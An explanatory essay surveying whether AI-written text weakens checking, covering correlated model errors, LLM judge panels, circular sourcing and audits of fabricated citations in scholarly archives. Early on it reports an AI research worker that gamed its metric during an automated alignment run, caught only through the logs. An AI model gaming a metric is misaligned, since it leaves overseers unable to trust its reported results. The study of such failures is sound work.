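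According to the paper, AI research is likely to be more correlated than human research because agents share weights, training data and training methods. In its example, ten papers each suggest that the next agent is safe, but all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how agents behave. A reviewer who checks an eleventh paper against those ten will find that it agrees with them. The shared theory is harder to notice when there are many papers. An assessment might draw on far more than anyone can read, so the reviewer may have to rely on a model's summary of them.

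The remaining reason is that some AI-generated arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. A reviewer who can't follow an argument can still ask whether the results it builds on are sound, but this helps little if the arguments for those results are also too unfamiliar to follow.

This case rests mostly on arguments rather than measurements. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which analyses logs of automated research by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, gives one relevant example. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric. The error was hard to see in the result, but the logs revealed it, so reviewers may be able to catch such errors if they have the logs.

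Bowkis and colleagues also explain why most sciences survive undetected errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A measurement began that correction, and a literature full of confident AI-written papers would not have changed the result. Alignment has no safe equivalent, because an over-optimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anybody finds the mistake. The pessimists' case is therefore stronger for alignment than for physics.

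A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the LessWrong summary of the paper, expects less false confidence than Bowkis and colleagues do. The commenter expects readers who know that some AI-made work is bad, but not which, to discount all of it, so millions of AI-generated papers might shift their opinions only as much as thousands of human ones would. This is a good reply to the fear that reviewers will be badly misled, but it doesn't restore the saving, because a reader who discounts a result that takes too much work to check can't use it.

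### Checking a sample

A reply to step 4 is that a checker doesn't have to follow every reference. The conference organizer relied on the same idea when drawing requirements at random. In the illustrative example, a checker who follows one randomly chosen source at each level examines four sources in 40 minutes instead of 40 sources in 400. If a third of the sources below the first are bad, scattered at random, the checker will find at least one about 70% of the time. If the only bad source is at the bottom level, the chance of finding it is 1 in 27.

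Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what a passed sample is worth. A document contains $n$ claims. If it is unreliable, $f$ of them are false. The checker picks $b$ at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. An unreliable document passes with probability

$$q=\binom{n-f}{b}\Big/\binom{n}{b},$$

and if the checker began with a probability $p$ that the document was reliable, a pass raises it to $p/(p+(1-p)q)$.

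Suppose a document has 80 claims, and either all of them are true or two are false. A checker considers the two possibilities equally likely and has time to check five claims. If two claims are false, the checker will still miss both 88% of the time, so finding no errors raises the checker's confidence in the document only from 50% to 53%. To reach 80%, the checker has to examine 40 claims. If the document had only ten claims, checking five would be enough. Simulations with claims from two public fact-checking datasets matched the formula, as expected, because the simulated checker never made a mistake.

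Anyone with a language model can therefore easily weaken a spot check by adding true sentences, which make the document more likely to pass and a pass less informative. Checking the important claims instead of random ones would help, but somebody has to choose them. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key papers for a safety assessment, but object that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

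As with the conference schedule, a sample can show that a document or a literature is broadly sound. The reply therefore rebuts step 4 when that is all the reader needs to know, but not when a decision depends on one particular claim.

### Checking once for everyone

Another reply, directed at step 5, is that even if tracing a claim takes 400 minutes, not everyone has to do it. If one person traces the claim and records the result for a hundred readers, the work averages four minutes per reader. Williamson's own account is an example, since any editor who finds it can reject the citation without writing to him.

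Ma proposes building such records into research. Alongside a paper, the author would publish a "blueprint", a graph that shows which evidence and assumptions support which claims, so that reviewers can check one piece at a time and attach objections to it. The idea comes from mathematicians who use Lean, a proof assistant that either accepts or rejects each step. Other sciences have no such test, and Ma acknowledges that someone could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. No one has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers any time.

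The larger difficulty is that a register of verified claims is one more thing to look up, so step 2 applies to it. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If half of the claims people submit are false, 5% of the register will be false. If models flood the register with submissions and 90% are false, 32% of it will be false. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery through AI, also examines how imperfect verification affects what gets accepted. It finds that when checking takes far more resources than generating, the capacity for checking limits the rate of discovery.

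Reusing model-written sources does work when the record is hard to fake and the verifier is strict enough for the volume of output. Recording sources at the time of writing can help. *ScientistOne*, an automated research system, has its writing model tag each sentence that contains a number with a line in the experiment log, and a program then compares the two. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and *ScientistOne* (2026) attributes most of the 12 failures to the program misreading the text. Tracing numbers this way takes almost no extra work, but the program checks only that they match to within 5%, so a tag that points to a matching number from the wrong experiment would also pass.

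### Letting AI do the tracing

If models have made sources cheap to write, they might also make them cheap to trace. This is also an objection to step 5, because it would shorten the ten minutes per source. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write deliberately false news articles and gave the articles to an AI fact-checking agent with web search. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writing model to 169 for the cheapest, and web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost.

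Pessimists can point to the ratio, which matters to a platform that has to screen every upload, and better models may not improve it. Ma argues that low-effort authors and paper mills will keep using whatever is cheap, and that each of their papers needs its own check. But someone verifying one claim cares about the absolute price. At 18 cents a source, examining all 40 sources in the illustrative example would cost about seven dollars, far less than paying a person for a day's work.

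So the reply shows that a saving remains, at least for claims that public documents can settle. It is less successful on accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that some fabricated articles cited real institutions for claims that the agent could not settle without an expert or unpublished data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two ways of tracing numbers to an agent's files. A language model confirmed more of the traceable claims than their rule-based checker did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The rule-based checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of the claims it examined. The rest went back to a person. Most of those in the labelled samples were traceable too, so treating them as false would have been a mistake.

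Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Easier tracing also doesn't help if every branch ends in more text of the same kind, such as another paper that cites the Williamson article.

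## The case that independence matters, not authorship

Another paper that cites the Williamson article would be no better evidence if a person had written all of it, since that person would still have copied the reference. But some model-written pages are good sources. Suppose a weather service uses a model to turn each day's rain-gauge reading into a short report. Anyone checking a claim that it rained in Leeds on Tuesday can use the report, because it is based on the gauge reading and not on the claim.

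On the third view, the pessimists should worry about whether a source is independent of the claim being checked, rather than who wrote it. A model-written source can be independent, and a human-written one isn't if its author copied the claim. Independence requires only that the source's errors be unrelated to the claim's. A true claim and a good source will still usually agree, because both depend on the same fact, such as whether it rained.

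### What an agreeing source is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much copying matters. Take an invented source that supports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A checker who thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and then finds that the source supports it, should raise that to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=90\%.$$

Now let $c$ be the probability that the source was derived from the claim, in which case it agrees whether the claim is true or not. The source then supports a true claim with probability $c+0.9(1-c)$ and a false one with probability $c+0.1(1-c)$. Starting again from 50%, the checker's belief after finding agreement is

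$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{agreement})=\frac{0.9+0.1c}{1+c}.$$

This is 83% at $c=0.1$ and 63% at $c=0.5$. At $c=0.9$ it is only 52%, so the lookup is hardly worth doing. The formula has no term for who wrote the source, so authorship can matter only by changing $c$ or the source's accuracy.

Three independent sources of this kind raise the belief from 50% to 99.9%, but three copies of one source raise it only to 90%, the same as one source alone. If each of three sources separately has a 50% chance of having been derived from the claim, their agreement raises the belief to 84%, so together they support the claim less than one source that the checker knows to be independent.

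Disagreement keeps its full weight. A source derived from the claim would have agreed with it, so a source that contradicts the claim must be one of the others, and the belief falls to 10% whatever the value of $c$. This helps to explain why one denial from Williamson can outweigh 43 citations. (It assumes that people and models copy accurately. The two versions of the Williamson citation give different years, and neither is right.)

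A model can also copy its claim from the source. If it took a figure from a clinical trial report, opening the report confirms that the model copied the figure correctly, but whether the figure is true depends on the trial. Finding the claim's original evidence is useful, but the checker shouldn't count the model's answer and the report as two independent pieces of evidence.

Pessimists can accept all of this algebra and reply that checkers seldom know $c$. To find it, a checker has to trace the source, which is the work pessimists said would use up the saving. Authorship, when a checker can see it, is at least a clue. A model that made a mistake in an answer may repeat it on a web page without copying, and the page will then agree with the answer just as a copy would. How useful the clue is depends on how often models repeat one another's mistakes, which researchers can measure.

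### Circular reporting before language models

People produced derived sources long before models did. Journalists and intelligence analysts use the term circular reporting when one piece of information arrives through several channels and so appears to be confirmed. The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which was based on forged documents, reached American analysts this way. An unnamed US intelligence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die* described it as "the same bad information coming in different doors".

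Wikipedia made circular sourcing easier. In 2009 somebody added the wrong release year, 1991, to its article on a Casio wristwatch, and in 2011 the BBC repeated it. Editors usually treat the BBC as reliable, so its article made the error hard to remove, even though people who asked primary sources kept hearing that the year was 1989. Editors restored the correct year for good only in 2019, after a television station's report on the mistake gave them something to cite. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had named this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

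Sometimes the person checking a claim is the origin of the story that seems to confirm it. Before writing *Roots*, Alex Haley told a group of Gambian experts the story of his ancestor Kunta Kinte. He later met a man in the village of Juffure who told him a very similar story, and Haley took it as confirmation. Researchers later concluded that the man was retelling Haley's own account, so $c$ in the formula was 1.

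Scholars can also repeat a claim without adding evidence for it. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, published in 2025, traces two claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents dating back as far as 1966. Some chains of citations end at a document that makes the claim without giving a source, and others at a document that doesn't make the claim at all. In medicine, a 2014 review, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, describes a similar network around an operation to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. The 51 follow-up studies mostly cited people who believed in the operation, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. The review draws on earlier work by Greenberg, who found that citation alone can turn a hypothesis into an accepted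 fact.

These cases support the claim that human authorship doesn't guarantee independence, which is half of the third view. They don't show that the problem is the same size as it was before models. If most human authors do some checking and most careless users of models do none, the spread of model-written text will raise the average $c$.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The other half of the view requires some model-written sources to have errors unrelated to the claim's. One way to find such sources is to use text from a different model than the one that made the claim. This works only if different models make different mistakes.

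Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{A_{\text{obs}}-A_{\text{exp}}}{1-A_{\text{exp}}}$$

To find the observed agreement $A_{\text{obs}}$ on a multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all the questions. The expected agreement $A_{\text{exp}}$ is what two models would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For questions with $k$ options it is

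$$A_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracies imply, and higher values mean that they share more mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, are both wrong on 5%, and always put all their probability on one option. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 81.3% of questions. If they choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, they agree on 90%, and CAPA is 0.46. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on 85%, and CAPA is 0.20. An older measure, which records only whether each model was right, gives 0.44 in both cases. The distinction matters for checking because a checker that makes a different mistake from the one in the claim will still disagree with the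 claim.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models' answers to two standard sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers did not establish its cause.

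*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with the one third expected from choosing randomly among three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance, which is lower because most of those questions had ten options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many.

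Models with different names can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A user who checked one against the other would have had good reason to think they were independent.

Models often agree even on questions that, unlike leaderboard questions, have no right answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) told each of 13 models to write hard multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in subjects such as physics and law, and to mark one option as correct. Other models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the question-writing model had first written a paragraph about the concept, although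 the answering models never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and chose the marked option much less often than the models did.

Some of this success comes from clues in the wording, such as a correct option that is longer than the others, but none of the clues that Zhou and colleagues tested fully explains it. The models are now old, but the experiment is still the closest of these to the fabricated-citation problem, because it shows one model confirming another's invention without either having copied it. The models were more likely to recognise that a concept was imaginary when the researchers showed them the paragraph and asked directly whether the concept was real. A checker should therefore probably ask first whether a thing exists.

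### How many votes a panel of models has

Asking more models is a natural response, and AI developers already do it, using panels of models to grade answers. The value of such a panel depends on its error correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. A formula borrowed from survey statistics turns $n$ correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

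$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

That correlation comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task closely resembles the judging step in search-based fact-checking. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and that verdict was right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The panel did no better than its best member.

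Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to label products for online shops, reports that errors in a panel of 21 judges made from different models and prompts correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

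| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models, five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

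In the last row, strong and weak models share few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07 between them, so adding the weak ones doubled the effective votes of the six leading models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. As Hossain and colleagues point out, effective votes measure independent information and do not predict how often the majority will be right.

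An average correlation can also understate how often every model is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, about 3%. That is far more than the correlations between pairs of models predict, and the gap remained with only one model per provider. With only 16 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%.

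Some apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, since two models that are both right will seem to share an error if the key is wrong. Mistakes in the key don't seem to affect the averages much. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the reference answers, the correlation among their ten open judges moved only from 0.21 to 0.23. The objection is harder to dismiss for matters of judgement. Where Kohli's 100 people were divided, a reading shared by nine models and a minority of the people may be defensible.

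People share errors too, though apparently fewer. Kohli calculated 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the same items, against 2.2 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events, a task without multiple-choice options. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while typical figures for human forecasters are between 0.1 and 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on different events. This matters because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with more surprises can produce higher correlations.

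### Judges that favour their relatives

A model that grades another model's answers without a key can rely only on its own knowledge. If it would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this effect by making one model the judge and using its answers as the key for grading the others. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

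Excluding a judge's own family doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Goel and colleagues, nine judges graded free-text answers from a range of models, and all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, though it was weaker in the larger judges. They couldn't test whether similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

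This bias differs from a preference for a familiar style, which may also affect a checker that retrieves its own model's text from the web. A judge with no stylistic preferences would still accept errors it shares with the model it is checking.

### Fewer mistakes or less similar ones

In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the two things that make checkers fail together. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

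$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap to expect from unrelated errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims, and 5% of false claims are accepted by both. The correlation between their errors is then 0.44. Halving the correlation would reduce false agreement from 5% to 3%. Halving each model's error rate at the same correlation would reduce it to 2.4%, so improving accuracy helps slightly more in this example.

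The researchers tested 15 open models on claims from five datasets. They compared the models' stated answers with the results of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. That activity might indicate that a claim is false even when the model answers "yes". If this happened on different claims for different models, the probe results might be more independent of one another than the stated answers.

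The probes did reduce false agreement, from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%. The 13.3% is for stated answers adjusted to match the probes' acceptance rate. Before this adjustment, the models accepted claims so often that false agreement was 30.2%. But the probes' improvement came from their greater accuracy. The overlap expected from unrelated errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation itself was 0.25 for the stated answers and 0.28 for the probes, a difference within the margin of error.

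By contrast, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a checker would gain much more from finding a pair with a low rate than from picking models from different families.

These results show that the third view needs correcting, because a source's accuracy matters as well as its independence. An accurate source that shares some of the claim's errors can be better evidence than an independent one that is often wrong. The Bayes calculation accounts for accuracy with its 90% and 10% figures, but a rule such as "always check with a different model" does not.

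Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave both models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both must share an error. The method misses consistent errors, because two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right. Similarly, a judge would see no sign of a false belief that two debaters share.

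### A differently built judge

Ordinary language models may share errors because they are built alike. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this in September and October 2026 with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model receives a piece of work and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict. It writes no text, while the language models in the comparison reason before they answer.

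The researchers took seven sets of essays, chatbot replies and similar work that people had graded. From each set they picked the 12 mistakes about which Jev was most confident, then checked how three language models had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition was to be expected, since a judge that tends to grade harshly will often give the same low grade independently. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other work with the same human grade on the same criterion. This predicted that 50.3% of verdicts would repeat the mistake. For the Decider's confident mistakes, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, against a predicted 47.9%.

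When a cheap checker passes only its doubtful cases to a second checker, its confident mistakes matter most. Jev gave these wrong verdicts with high confidence, so such a system would have kept them. Checking them with a language model as well would usually have confirmed them.

The study doesn't establish where the shared mistakes come from. The human graders had instructions that none of the models saw, so what look like shared errors may come from not knowing those rules. In the sets where several people graded each item, the graders also disagreed on most of the items that Jev confidently got wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch list shared training data and overly literal reading as other possible causes. The Decider also has a link to one of the three language models in the comparison that the companies' names don't reveal. The training code its makers released uses an OpenAI model to label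 some examples, and the language model in the comparison is from the same family.

### From test questions to web pages

All these studies measure models' verdicts, while a checker who searches the web finds documents. Most of the tests also offered only a few possible answers. Two models that both miss a four-option question have only three wrong answers to choose from, but two web pages that misdate a battle can give many different dates, and a careful reader will notice if they disagree. Errors may therefore coincide less often in open text, though they still can. The invented experts Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen turned up in hundreds of separately produced documents.

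The rate of shared error also depends on the subject. Gorbett and colleagues found that when two models both accepted a simple statement, such as a comparison of two numbers, the statement was false less than 3% of the time. On three other sets of claims, typical rates for the models' stated answers ranged from 8% to 37%. Benchmark designers look for questions that models find difficult, so the rate may be lower for ordinary facts, such as the population of Leeds. But a low rate for ordinary facts wouldn't help much with obscure ones, which people are more likely to look up.

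Test results probably also understate the problem because they leave out copying. The experimenters put each question to each model separately, so no model could copy another's answer. On the web, pages copy one another as well as sharing mistakes. The benchmarks provide evidence about shared mistakes but not about how often a page was derived from the claim it seems to confirm, so they can't supply a value for $c$.

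The material a model worked from may matter more than which model it was. Most of these tests gave the models little besides a question, so their verdicts depended heavily on their training. But a model writing a web page may have worked from a database, an interview transcript or a press release. Two reports that the same model wrote from different rain gauges could be close to independent. If two unrelated models summarise the same mistaken press release, their pages will agree and both will be wrong.

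## How far fabricated citations have entered the scholarly record

Benchmark tests can't show how many sources are copied or invented, but researchers have begun to count the invented ones in academic reference lists. Papers are dated, so they can compare lists from before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

The largest count comes from an audit that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025 in four archives. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). They took a one-in-ten sample of the fourth, PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

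### Counting titles that match nothing

The researchers didn't try to convict individual references. They looked for titles that no database contains, in four stages:

1. A program extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, weeded out entries that were probably not academic works. The unmatched share fell to 2.33%.
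3. The researchers repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if Google Scholar had a clear record of the work, or if several papers cited it.

Some of the titles that remained unmatched were real, such as works that no database covers, but such titles existed before ChatGPT too. The unmatched share held fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply, so Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as their method's ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated. If 1% of titles went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% in a later month (invented figures), they would estimate that 0.4% of that month's titles were fabricated.

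| Archive | Papers audited | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last monthly figure seems to be scaled up to the whole of PubMed Central, since 0.27% of the sample's references would be only about 800 a month. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This number is an estimate of an excess, not a count from a list of false references.

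Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. If authors started citing more obscure reports, for example, the method would count the increase as fabrication. The main evidence against this explanation is that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern holds for individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively connect with AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically.

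Fabricated references are thinly spread. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match no known work rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match no known work rose by only 0.1 points. An editor who watches for obviously bogus reference lists will therefore miss most of the problem. Checking for familiar names doesn't help much either, because when an invented reference credits a real researcher, that person has on average 69% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references, so the reader may well recognise the name.

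### What moderators and reviewers remove

arXiv's moderators turn away some submissions, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were presumably rejecting the manuscripts for other faults. They still let most of the problem through: an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv appear on the site.

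Peer review removes even less. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references survived. If some of these were real works missing from the databases, journals had no reason to remove them, so the survival rate of fabricated ones could be lower. The tenth of biomedical journals with the highest impact had markedly lower rates than the rest, and the bottom tenth had higher ones, with no clear trend in between.

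A survey in *GhostCite* helps explain this. Of 30 reviewers who answered, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

### Entries with nothing behind them

For anyone who checks references by looking them up, the audit's most worrying finding is that the rate of citation-only entries in Google Scholar has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four archives.

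These entries also weaken the audit, because its last stage accepts a title with at least three citations. If ten papers each cite a different invented article, all ten references stay in the unmatched pool, but if they all cite the same one, Google Scholar shows ten citations and none of the references stay in the pool. The more widely a fabrication spreads, the less likely the audit is to count it. A later fall in the measured rate could therefore mean that authors had become more careful, or that the same fabrications had become more widely cited.

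Growth in citation-only entries doesn't prove that people copy from them, because two authors could get the same invented title from models that tend to make similar errors. But people do copy errors of this kind. *GhostCite* found a wrong title for AugMix, a real paper on image recognition, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations of the wrong title. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they mostly take references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41.5% of authors paste references in without checking them. With so little checking, an invented article could soon collect three citations.

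*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), a study of conferences on language technology, gives a clear example of an invented paper in Google Scholar's index. Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts" as a paper from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The researchers found no such paper at that meeting and nothing with a similar title elsewhere, yet at least two later papers cite it. They argue that a fabricated reference is poor evidence that the citing author used AI, since the author may have taken it from a database in good faith.

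*GhostCite* applied a stricter rule than Zhao and colleagues. It counted as invalid a 2018 article on hidden circuits in computer chips that appears only in Google Scholar's citation records, with volume and page numbers that don't fit the journal. Yet it also says the article might be an internal or restricted paper, because a consistent group of researchers cites it. A checker can't tell from a citation-only entry whether the work is real, so accepting such entries lets fabrications through, while rejecting them wrongly marks some real but hard-to-obtain works as invalid.

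### Why the audits disagree

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. It covered 125.6 million references in 2,471,758 PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%.

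The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference: one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That share rose about tenfold. In its announcement of the audit, the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works, reports a twelvefold rise, but it is counting references, and some papers contain many fabricated ones. In one article, 18 of 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

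The two audits found very different rates of fabrication, although both cover PubMed Central. Topaz's figures imply that about 0.008% of the checked references in 2025 were fabricated, assuming the period's averages of 1.4 fabrications per affected paper and 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues put the rate for August 2025 at 0.27%, more than 30 times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from the 23% of references that Topaz's team excluded. An invented article has no PubMed identifier, so it could enter the audit only if its reference carried another article's identifier. If all the fabrications that Zhao and colleagues estimated were among the excluded references, about 1.2% of that group would be fabricated, which is plausible. The Lancet audit also tested whether the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed, according to Practical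 Neurology. Its figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if databases cover recent citations less well, or too low because of the three-citation rule.

In three smaller audits, people confirmed each case. *GhostCite* covered 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from six language-technology conferences. *Testing Our Foundations*, by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a February 2027 conference, covered 113,588 references from research on computing education.

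| Audit | Papers with at least one bad reference | Bad references as a share of those collected | What counted as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | Not comparable | 0.27% (August 2025) | Rise in unmatched titles since 2022 |
| Topaz's team, PubMed Central | 0.22% (2025) | About 0.003% (2023–26) | Identifier doesn't fit and title can't be found |
| *GhostCite* | 1.61% (2025) | About 0.03% (2020–25) | Title can't be found or is badly wrong |
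| Sakai and colleagues | 2.59% (2025) | Not counted | No such work, or several details wrong |
| Denny and colleagues | 2.3% (one 2026 conference) | About 0.03% (2021–26) | Demonstrably false details |

Newspapers could truthfully report either that one paper in 40 contains a fabricated reference or that one reference in 30,000 is fabricated. The rate per paper is usually much higher because a paper has dozens of references. Sakai and colleagues can give only the rate per paper because they stopped checking each paper once they had found one fabrication.

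Software also raises many false alarms. *GhostCite*'s program flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month establishing that 739 of them, or 29%, were invalid. Of the 2,950 papers that Sakai and colleagues' program picked out, 295 contained a fabrication. The confirmation rate was about 5% when a paper had a single suspicious reference and 77% when it had four or more. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 candidates. In 229 of 828 records they examined by hand, the reference was correct in the paper itself but didn't match the publisher's data, often because of something as small as an accented letter in a surname.

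Failed lookups can distort a rate just as badly. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* reports that 74.2% of the citations in chatbots' answers to orthodontics questions counted as fabricated under a strict rule. The figure rose to 89.8% when the researchers also counted citations whose lookup had crashed as fabricated.

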